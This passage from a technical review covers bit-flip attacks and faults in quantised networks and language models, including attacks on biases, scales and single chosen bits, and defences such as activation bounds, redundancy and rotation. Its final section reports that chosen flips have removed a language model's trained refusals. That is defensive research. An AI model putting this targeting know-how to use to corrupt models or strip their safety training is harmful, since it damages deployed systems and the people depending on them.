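| ResNet18 | 4 bits | 81.7% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mostly 6 bits | 63% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mostly 4 bits | 62% | 96% |

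The two ResNet18 versions are weak, with clean accuracy more than 13 points below that of the 8-bit version. Better-trained ones might withstand a few more flips, but there is little reason to expect a different outcome, because reducing the precision of the weights does not change the attacked tensors. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) reports that Nvidia's processors add the products of 8-bit, 4-bit and even 1-bit numbers into an int32 total.

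Narrower weights also increase the share of a network's bits in wide values. In the speech network, cutting the weights from 8 bits to 4 would raise this share from 9.7% to about 18%, and binarising them would raise it to about 46%. At a given bit error rate, the number of flips in the biases stays the same, but if a fixed number of flips lands at random across the network, more of them hit a bias.

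Even a binarised network keeps some tensors in high precision because, as Abumandour and colleagues point out, binarising them as well would reduce accuracy too much. This fits the suggestion that Galil and colleagues broke a binarised network by flipping bits in its higher-precision values.

### Why activation bounds do not help

Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger, which caps each layer's outputs at their normal maximum, to the six convolutional networks and repeated the attack with the same flips. The success rate did not change in any network, even though a corrupted bias produces an enormous total, which seems like the kind of error an activation bound should catch.

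An int8 network already limits its activations. The software scales the 32-bit total down, then clips it to the range 0 to 255, which is all an 8-bit code can hold. Jacob and colleagues noticed in 2017 that this clipping can make ReLU6 redundant. Training tends to fit the scale so that normal activations use all 256 codes, and ReLU6 then has nothing to clip.

Engineers choose the 8-bit range by running sample inputs through the network and recording the activations. Ranger sets its bounds in almost the same way, and in 91% of the activation layers they were exactly the ends of the int8 range. In the example, the corrupted bias produces a total of 99,467, but the conversion to 8 bits reduces it to 6, a normal value, before it reaches Ranger.

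Even with capping, a bit flip that makes a bias very large leaves the whole channel stuck at its maximum for every input. This is worse than a corrupted convolution weight under the same cap, because a bias does not depend on the inputs. If the flip instead makes the bias a large negative number, ReLU sets the channel to 0 everywhere, and the cap has no effect.

Abumandour and colleagues also tried stricter limits, with a separate bound for each channel at the output of every operation, including the class scores. CoarseHammer still succeeded in 96.8% to 100% of runs on five of the six networks, but its success rate on ResNet50 fell from 89.8% to 66.5%. ResNet50 was already the hardest to break, and the test stopped at 32 flips, so the bounds may only have increased the number of flips needed. The bounds can lower the value at which a channel gets stuck, but the channel still carries no information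 about the image.

Zeroing might work better than capping, since it would at least stop the corrupted channel from sending a strong false signal. But it would have to happen before the conversion to 8 bits, because FT-ClipAct zeroes activations above a threshold, and after the conversion no activation in an int8 network can exceed the top of the range. A check on the 32-bit total could easily distinguish 99,467 from a normal value. Int8 software usually combines the sum, bias, clipping and activation function into one operation, so adding this check would mean changing that operation rather than placing a new layer after it. Abumandour and colleagues did not test this approach.

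### Combining the two defences

In a fully quantised network, quantisation and activation bounds overlap as defences. Converting activations to 8 bits already bounds them, so adding Ranger or ReLU6 is mostly redundant. Using both therefore gives less protection than the sum of what each gives alone.

ReLU6 and 8-bit quantisation both leave int32 biases exposed to bit flips. Quantisation limits how far a flip can move an 8-bit code but not an int32 bias, and ReLU6 turns the resulting error into a value that looks normal. Activation bounds could still help in networks that quantise only the weights, because their floating-point activations have no built-in ceiling. The Ranger test did not include any such network or the language models.

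### Scales as single points of failure

A corrupted bias affects one channel. A corrupted scale can affect a whole layer. *From Arithmetic to Logic* analyses this case for layers whose weights share a scale S and a zero-point Z, the integer code that stands for the real value 0. A unit without a bias then computes

y = S × [x₁(w₁ − Z) + x₂(w₂ − Z) + … + xₙ(wₙ − Z)]

where the w's are the stored weight codes. A flip in one of them changes one term. A flip in Z shifts every term, and a flip in S multiplies the whole sum. Suppose a unit has 576 inputs with an average of 0.5, and weights with a scale of 0.5/127. Changing one weight by 128 steps shifts the total by about 0.25. Changing the zero-point by 128 steps shifts it by about 145.

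Such a flip is unlikely to happen by chance. *From Arithmetic to Logic* calculates the share of a layer's bits that belong to these two values. In a layer with 36,864 8-bit weights, an 8-bit zero-point and a 32-bit scale, that share is about 0.014%. The paper concludes that this kind of quantisation is less robust than pure integers but still more robust than floating point on average. Its formula leaves out the biases, so it understates how often a random flip hits a sensitive value in a typical int8 network.

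Gongye and Fei tested scales in practice in *One Flip Away from Chaos* (2024). They flipped every bit in the 5.8-kilobyte file of a small int8 MNIST classifier, one at a time, and ran each damaged version on a commercial AMD-Xilinx AI accelerator. They then repeated the experiment on an ordinary processor, using PyTorch's format for deployed models.

| Effect of one flip | Accelerator | PyTorch |
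|---|---|---|
| Accuracy unaffected | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Relative accuracy drop below 20% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Relative accuracy drop of 20% or more | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Program fails | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| System freezes | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The paper calls a bit a single point of failure if flipping it causes any of the last three effects. This applies to about 21% of the bits on the accelerator (about 25% according to the abstract) and about 40% in PyTorch.

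These shares are weak evidence about the weights. Weights and biases took up only about a tenth of the accelerator's file, and 0.33% of their bits were single points of failure. Most of the other single points of failure were in program code, labels and settings. In a network with millions of weights, the weights would probably fill much more of the file and the overall share of such bits would be lower. A crash is also easier to notice than a network that keeps running and gives wrong answers.

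The damaging parameter flips were mainly in the output layer's biases. Flipping one of the top two bits of such a bias lowered accuracy from 93.12% to as little as 46.28%. The same flips did much less harm in the PyTorch version, so Gongye and Fei looked for a weakness common to both systems and found it in the scales.

In one example, a flip in the top bit changed a scale from 134 to 6. The accelerator divides each total by the scale before storing it as an 8-bit activation, so the results became about 22 times as large, and most of them landed at the top or bottom of the 8-bit range. The network's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

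Gongye and Fei flipped the most significant bit of each layer's scale in two int8 ImageNet classifiers. In ResNet-18, more than half of these flips reduced accuracy from 72.2% to about 0.1%. In ResNet-50, 35% of the flips reduced it from 77.3% to about 0.1%. Flips near the input usually did more damage. Flips in layers with a shortcut connection around them did less, since part of the signal bypassed the corrupted layer. The experiment covers only the most significant bit, so it doesn't show what an average bit flip in a scale would do.

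A flipped scale can also make activations too small, which no upper limit can detect. In Jacob and colleagues' scheme, the network multiplies each total by a number M, calculated from the scales and stored as

M = M₀ / 2ⁿ

where M₀ is always at least 0.5 and below 1. The highest bit of M₀ is worth 0.5, so it is always 1, and flipping it can only shrink M. If the example layer's output has the same scale as its input, M is 0.5/127, or 0.504/2⁷. The flip reduces M₀ from 0.504 to 0.004. Every total then becomes 128 times too small, and the example unit's activation falls from 0.353 to 0. Gongye and Fei give this as a reason why range restriction does not easily carry over to scales.

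Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, found the same weakness in quantised vision transformers. Attacking the scale factors took 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best earlier method to reach an equal or higher success rate. Attacks using 50 flips succeeded more than 90% of the time in all five architectures tested.

### Protecting the small tensors separately

Most existing defences against chosen flips cover only the weights. Abumandour and colleagues cite one that leaves out biases and normalisation parameters because it assumes these tensors are too small for an attacker to hit precisely. CoarseHammer undermines that assumption, since almost any flip in these tensors helps the attacker. Other defences guard the top bits of int8 weights or the layers that a search for the worst bits would select, but CoarseHammer doesn't need to target either.

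Gongye and Fei recommend triple redundancy for critical systems. Where that is too expensive, they suggest error-correcting memory together with an error-correcting code for every four-byte block of the model file. They want to protect the entire file because they found single points of failure in nearly every part of it.

Protecting only the high-precision parameters would take much less memory than protecting the weights as well. ResNet18's biases take up about 19 kilobytes, and its weights take up 11 megabytes. A Hamming code needs six check bits for a 32-bit value, so it would add less than 4 kilobytes. Keeping two extra copies of every bias, with a majority vote on each bit, would add 38 kilobytes. If 32 random flips landed among the three copies, two of them would hit the same bit of the same bias only about once in 500 runs. An attacker would have to position flips exactly to defeat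 the vote, and so would lose the main advantage of CoarseHammer, which is that it doesn't need precision.

The theory in *From Arithmetic to Logic* supports this approach for scales and zero-points. If those values are free of faults, the remaining error comes only from individual weight codes and is again limited by the size of the codes. In some systems, though, the scales are hard to protect separately. On the accelerator that Gongye and Fei tested, the scales are stored in the program's instructions, so protecting them means protecting those instructions too.

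Another option is to store biases in fewer bits. Stutz and colleagues' 8-bit networks lost practically no accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, but other networks may need more precision, given Jacob and colleagues' warning about rounding errors. In the worked example, 17 bits would be enough for any bias between −6 and 6, and leaving out the other 15 would remove nearly all of the flips that push a channel to its limit regardless of the input. The largest remaining flips could still shift the total by several units.

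To recover from the damage, a system needs a clean copy of the parameters as well as a way to detect errors. Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve, which runs a smaller second network and repeats the calculation whenever the two networks disagree. After 20 flips in each network, it flagged more than 96% of inputs, but repeating the calculation did not help because the main network used the same corrupted biases again. A checksum also only detects the error, so the system still has to reload the parameters.

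Further training repaired some of the damage. Abumandour and colleagues kept training the convolutional networks for 50 passes through the data, flipping up to four bits in each pass. Accuracy fell to chance in 92% of the ResNet18 runs, 44% of the ResNet50 runs and every run of the other four networks.

Abumandour and colleagues tested no defence designed for the high-precision tensors, so the savings calculated here are theoretical. Even a perfect defence of those tensors would leave the weights exposed to an attacker who can read them.

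## Activation bounds and quantisation in language models

*RangeGuard* (2026) points out that most research on hardware faults in neural networks uses image classifiers. It also cites work by Sun and colleagues showing that errors spread differently in transformers, the architecture of today's language models. Int8 weights still make a transformer more resistant to random bit flips. Activation bounds are harder to transfer, because transformers have fewer places to apply them and a few of their normal activations are very large.

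### What changes in a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand. A transformer block updates this list twice. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP then processes each token separately. In both steps, the block adds the result to the old list instead of replacing it:

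new list = old list + f(normalised old list)

This shortcut is a residual connection. Anything already in the list, including an error, can reach the end of the model without passing through an activation function.

The MLP usually uses SiLU or GELU instead of ReLU:

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

GELU(x) = x × Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Much like ReLU, both functions turn large negative inputs into almost exactly 0 and leave large positive inputs almost unchanged.

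In many current models, including Llama and Qwen, the MLP multiplies the SiLU output by a second set of totals that go through no activation function, so an enormous negative total survives, as it did in the PReLU network. The main multiplications in attention have no ReLU-like function after them either. The 2019 survey's finding that about half of the weights were safe may therefore not hold for these models. Bounding only the activation functions would leave much of a transformer exposed, so a designer would also have to bound the other operations.

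Transformers do have some built-in protection, because each block normalises the list before using it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides every number by the root mean square of the d numbers in the list:

output = γᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

Unlike batch normalisation, RMSNorm divides by a value computed from the current input. If one of 4,096 numbers becomes enormous, its normalised value is about √4096 = 64 before multiplication by γ, however large it was. But the same division shrinks the other 4,095 numbers almost to zero, so the next layer receives hardly any information about the text.

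### Large activations that the model needs

Each position in a language model's list of activations is called a channel, and a few channels regularly hold much larger values than the rest. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports a channel in the small model OPT-125M that reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest channel reached 141.

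A ceiling of 6 would cut that activation from 141 to 6. With a connecting weight of 0.05, its contribution to a sum in the next layer would fall from 7.05 to 0.3, even with no flipped bits. The loss of clean accuracy could resemble the loss in AlexNet and VGG16 after the swap to ReLU6.

Setting the layer's ceiling at 141 would avoid this problem, but a fault could then push an ordinary channel from 0.2 to 141. Separate bounds for each channel, similar to FitAct's bounds for each neuron, look more suitable, though they could still miss errors in the channel whose normal range extends to 141. These effects are calculated rather than measured, since the tests in which Ranger and FitAct did well used convolutional networks.

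The question matters in practice because many language models quantise only their weights, so their activations have no automatic ceiling.

### One random flip in a float16 model

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how well language models tolerate random bit flips without added defences. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B in float16 on 13 tasks. They ran ten trials for each question, flipping one random bit per trial in either a stored weight or an activation.

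The average losses were small. Across the three models, the worst combination of task and fault reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 points on programming problems. But small average losses can include rare severe failures. A random bit flip in a float16 number has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. If every such flip ruined the answer and all others were harmless, accuracy would fall by 6.25% of its original value. When the weight fault was present from the start, the relative loss was smaller than this in 11 of the 13 tasks. Huang and colleagues also found that certain exponent bits cause most of the damage in float16.

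Weight faults did more harm than activation faults when the model wrote long answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, average accuracy fell from 42.43% to 40.18% when bit flips corrupted an activation while the model was reading the question, and to 38.23% when they corrupted a weight. A corrupted weight affects every token the model writes afterwards. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed when the fault came after the first token, because the model had already given its answer.

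Residual connections seem to dampen moderate errors, since each block adds to its input rather than replacing it. In Phi-3.5-mini, activation faults in the first 29 blocks left accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, between 81.26% and 82.21%. Faults in the last three blocks left it only one or two points lower, between 80.16% and 80.39%. Huang and colleagues explain that later blocks can correct an early error, whereas an error near the end almost directly affects the choice of token.

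The most sensitive operation in the last block was the one that shrinks the MLP's wide internal list of values back to its normal size. Faults there reduced Gemma-7B's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 85.01% to 74.58%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the reduction in size, which concentrates errors. Another possible reason is that the output enters the residual connection without passing through an activation function. A ceiling on SiLU therefore could not catch such a fault.

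### What a flip does in each format

In float16, a flip in the top exponent bit multiplies a small weight by 65,536, as happened in the GPUHammer experiment. Bfloat16 also uses 16 bits, but it has as many exponent bits as float32, so the same flip multiplies the weight by about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

The table shows what happens to the weight 0.15625 from the earlier examples. For the integer formats, it assumes that each group of 32 weights shares one float16 scale and that the largest magnitude in this weight's group is 0.5.

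| Flipped bit | Weight after the flip | Share of stored bits with this role |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit of a bfloat16 weight | 5.3 × 10³⁷ | 1 in 16 |
| Top exponent bit of a float16 weight | 10,240 | 1 in 16 |
| Sign bit of an int8 code | −0.346 | 2 in 17 |
| Sign bit of a 4-bit code | −0.429 | 2 in 9 |
| Top exponent bit of the scale, int8 group | about 10,300 | 1 in 272 |
| Top exponent bit of the scale, 4-bit group | about 9,400 | 1 in 144 |

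A random flip is thus 17 times less likely to multiply a weight by 65,536 in the int8 format than in float16, and nine times less likely in the 4-bit format, but such a flip multiplies all 32 weights in the group. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, replaces the float16 scale with an 8-bit power of two. Flipping the top bit of that scale usually multiplies the whole group by 2¹²⁸, so errors in a 4-bit network can be as extreme as those in bfloat16.

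Measured results confirm that int8 codes tolerate random flips well. Liu and Chen flipped 0.03% of the bits in the int8 weights of four language models, in 1,000 trials per model. They excluded scales, normalisation weights and the embeddings that represent input tokens. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would make prediction as hard:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

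where p is the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A good model scores below 10 on their test text, and they counted a score above 100 as a failure.

In Qwen2.5-7B, each trial flipped about 15.7 million bits, yet only 3.4% of trials failed. The other three models failed in 0.1% or 0.2% of trials. By contrast, Galil and colleagues found that with floating-point weights, one random flip in a top exponent bit reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 78% to 6%. The models and tests differ, but the gap in the number of flips is large.

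The rare int8 failures seem to come from a tiny number of exceptional bits. Liu and Chen traced representative failures to single flips that could ruin a model alone. If one such bit explains each failure in Qwen2.5-7B, the number K of exceptional bits follows from

1 − e^(−0.0003K) = 0.034

This gives about 115 bits out of 52 billion. They hardly matter for random flips, but a chosen flip could hit one of them.

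For 4-bit language models, the evidence from Abumandour and colleagues concerns the high-precision values around the codes, not the codes themselves.

### Single chosen flips

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) found that flipping one chosen bit can reduce a language model to chance accuracy or below, even in int8. They attacked seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on two tests, MMLU and SST-2 (which asks whether a film review is positive). With bfloat16 weights, a single flip was enough in all 14 combinations of model and test. When they could flip only int8 codes, a single flip was enough in 11 of the 14, and the other three took three to seven flips.

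| Bits open to attack | Cases in which one flip was enough | Damaging single flips found per model on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, bfloat16 model | 14 of 14 | 8 to 53 |
| Int8 codes only | 11 of 14 | 0 or 2 |
| Int8 codes and remaining floating-point values | 14 of 14 | 2 to 62 |

Quantisation therefore reduced the number of dangerous bits but usually did not eliminate them. The last row also shows the effect of leaving some values, such as normalisation weights, in floating point. In Gemma3-12B, five flips were needed on MMLU when Guo and colleagues could flip only int8 codes, but one was enough when they could also flip the floating-point values.

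These figures are the best of three runs, and each accuracy comes from only 100 questions. The counts are minimums because the researchers tested only a few promising bits. Still, the damage was too large to be sampling error and often carried over to other tasks. A flip chosen on MMLU reduced Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 23% to 0% on school mathematics problems and from 79% to 32% on easy science questions. Protecting only the most vulnerable part of that model would have left 18 damaging single flips elsewhere.

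Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that kept the changed weight within its layer's normal range, so a check for unusually large weights would miss all of them.

The sign-bit attack of Galil and colleagues has the same property, because it does not change a weight's size. They tested it with 50 mathematics problems on three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

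| Model | Clean accuracy | Chosen sign flips | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with random sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 2 | 0% | 70% after 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 4 | 4% | 80% after 100 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 17 | 0% | 92% after 100 |

The damaged models' errors were unlike ordinary mathematical mistakes. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, repeated the same sentence over and over. This is surprising because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. In one example with an exponent flip, the damaged subnetwork processed only about 4% of the tokens, yet the answer was nonsense from the first word. Galil and colleagues suggest that attention spreads the error from the affected tokens to the others.

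A single chosen flip in the top exponent bit reduced all three models to 0%. The researchers did not test exponent flips in quantised models.

### How rotation spreads the risk

Liu and Chen offer an explanation for why a bounded change to one int8 weight can do so much harm. The error in a layer's output is the change in the weight multiplied by its input:

output error = activation × change in weight

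The error from a bit flip equals the change in the weight multiplied by the activation. If a flip changes a weight by 0.5, an activation of 0.2 produces an error of 0.1, but an activation of 141 produces an error of 70.5. In OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, one identified flip ruined each model. The flip in Qwen2.5-7B raised perplexity from 6.13 to 428,000. All three flips hit weights connected to one of the two largest channels in their layer, which fits the formula, though three cases are few.

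Their defence, Rotated Robustness, spreads each large activation over many channels instead of cutting it off. It multiplies the activations X by a rotation matrix Q and the weights W by the reverse rotation:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The two rotations cancel, so in exact arithmetic the output stays the same. The simplest version mixes two activations a and b:

(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

For example, activations of 6 and 0.2 with weights of 0.05 and 0.1 give a weighted sum of 0.32. After rotation, the activations are 4.38 and 4.10, the weights are 0.106 and −0.035, and the sum is still 0.32. But a flip that adds 0.5 to the first weight now changes the sum by 2.19 instead of 3.

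Repeating the mixing doubles the number of channels that share the large activation. After k rounds, each of 2ᵏ channels carries a contribution of

original activation / √(2ᵏ)

With 11 rounds, an activation of 141 contributes only 3.1 to each of 2,048 channels, so a weight error of 0.5 turns that contribution into an output error of about 1.6. Contributions from several large channels can still add up, so the formula does not bound the whole activation.

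The method needs no retraining. It runs sample text through the model to find the large channels, rotates the weights once, and quantises them again. During use, it rotates only the activations. To save time, it mixes the largest channels more thoroughly than the others.

Rotation avoids the main drawback of a low activation bound because it preserves the information in the large activations. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.18 without rotation or bit flips, and 5.20 with rotation after 30 chosen bit flips.

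### Results and overhead

Liu and Chen compared their method with three others. FaR rewires connections so that the model depends less on its most important weights. RADAR uses checksums to detect corrupted groups of weights, which it then suppresses. QuaRot is an earlier rotation method, designed to make quantisation more accurate rather than to resist bit flips.

The chosen flips came from the 2019 Bit-Flip Attack, run separately against each protected version of eight models with a limit of 100 flips. The table gives the number of flips that raised perplexity above 100, and the added running time across four models. Reading time is the time to process the prompt, and writing time is the time to produce one token.

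| Defence | Random-flip failures, Qwen2.5-7B | Chosen flips to failure | Added reading time | Added writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 2 to 18 | – | – |
| FaR | 0% | 46 or fewer | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% |
| RADAR | 100% | 100 or fewer | 2% to 5% | −1% to 131% |
| QuaRot | 0% | 40 to over 100 | 14% to 68% | 4% to 15% |
| Rotated Robustness | 0% | 79 to over 100 | 5% to 14% | 0.5% to 10% |

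RADAR's failure under random flips is weak evidence of how well it works against a few chosen flips. At this error rate, about 70% of its groups of 512 weights contain a flip, so suppressing corrupted groups can remove much of the model. The running times for FaR and RADAR come from Liu and Chen's own implementations, on hardware the originals were not designed for.

Rotated Robustness increased storage by 0.1% to 0.6%. With it, Qwen2.5-7B stayed close to its clean accuracy on three multiple-choice tests after 100 chosen bit flips, scoring 71.5% on part of MMLU. QuaRot did about as well, at 71.25%. Rotated Robustness withstood more flips than QuaRot on only the three smallest of the eight models, which have 500 million parameters or fewer. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from rotation, and the main advantage of Rotated Robustness on larger models is speed. Models that already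 use QuaRot for quantisation may have gained some resistance to bit flips as a side effect.

Liu and Chen also calculated that an attacker would have to change between 1,906 and 12,197 bits to recreate each of the three single-flip failures in the rotated models. An attack can be easier than these numbers suggest, because the attacker can look for a different weakness. In OPT-125M, recreating the original error would take 1,906 changes, but the Bit-Flip Attack pushed perplexity above 100 with 79.

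Liu and Chen tested flips only in the int8 codes of the main weight matrices. Rotation does not protect normalisation weights, and the tests excluded the scales and the stored description of the rotation. A model's owner would have to protect all these values separately against attacks such as CoarseHammer.

### Accuracy and trained refusals

Chat models learn to refuse certain harmful requests, and a bit flip could damage this behaviour without making the model less capable. *TFL* (2026) cites earlier work in which fewer than 25 chosen flips bypassed a language model's safety training.

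Accuracy tests could completely miss bit flips that stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. MMLU does not measure refusals, so a model could lose them and keep its score. In image classifiers, deliberately chosen bit flips had already caused one specific error while leaving most other answers correct.

Guo and colleagues, Galil and colleagues, and Liu and Chen measured task accuracy or perplexity, not refusals, so their results do not establish whether int8 weights or rotation protect safety training. Ranger and FitAct were tested on image classifiers and steering networks, which do not refuse requests, so those tests cannot show whether activation bounds protect it either.

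Rotation might make refusals harder to remove if the attack depends on weights connected to very large activations, but it might not hinder an attack that uses many ordinary weights. To test this, researchers would have to measure refusal rates before and after the flips, in both the original and the protected model. They would also need the rate in the int8 model with no flips, since quantisation itself might change how often a model refuses.
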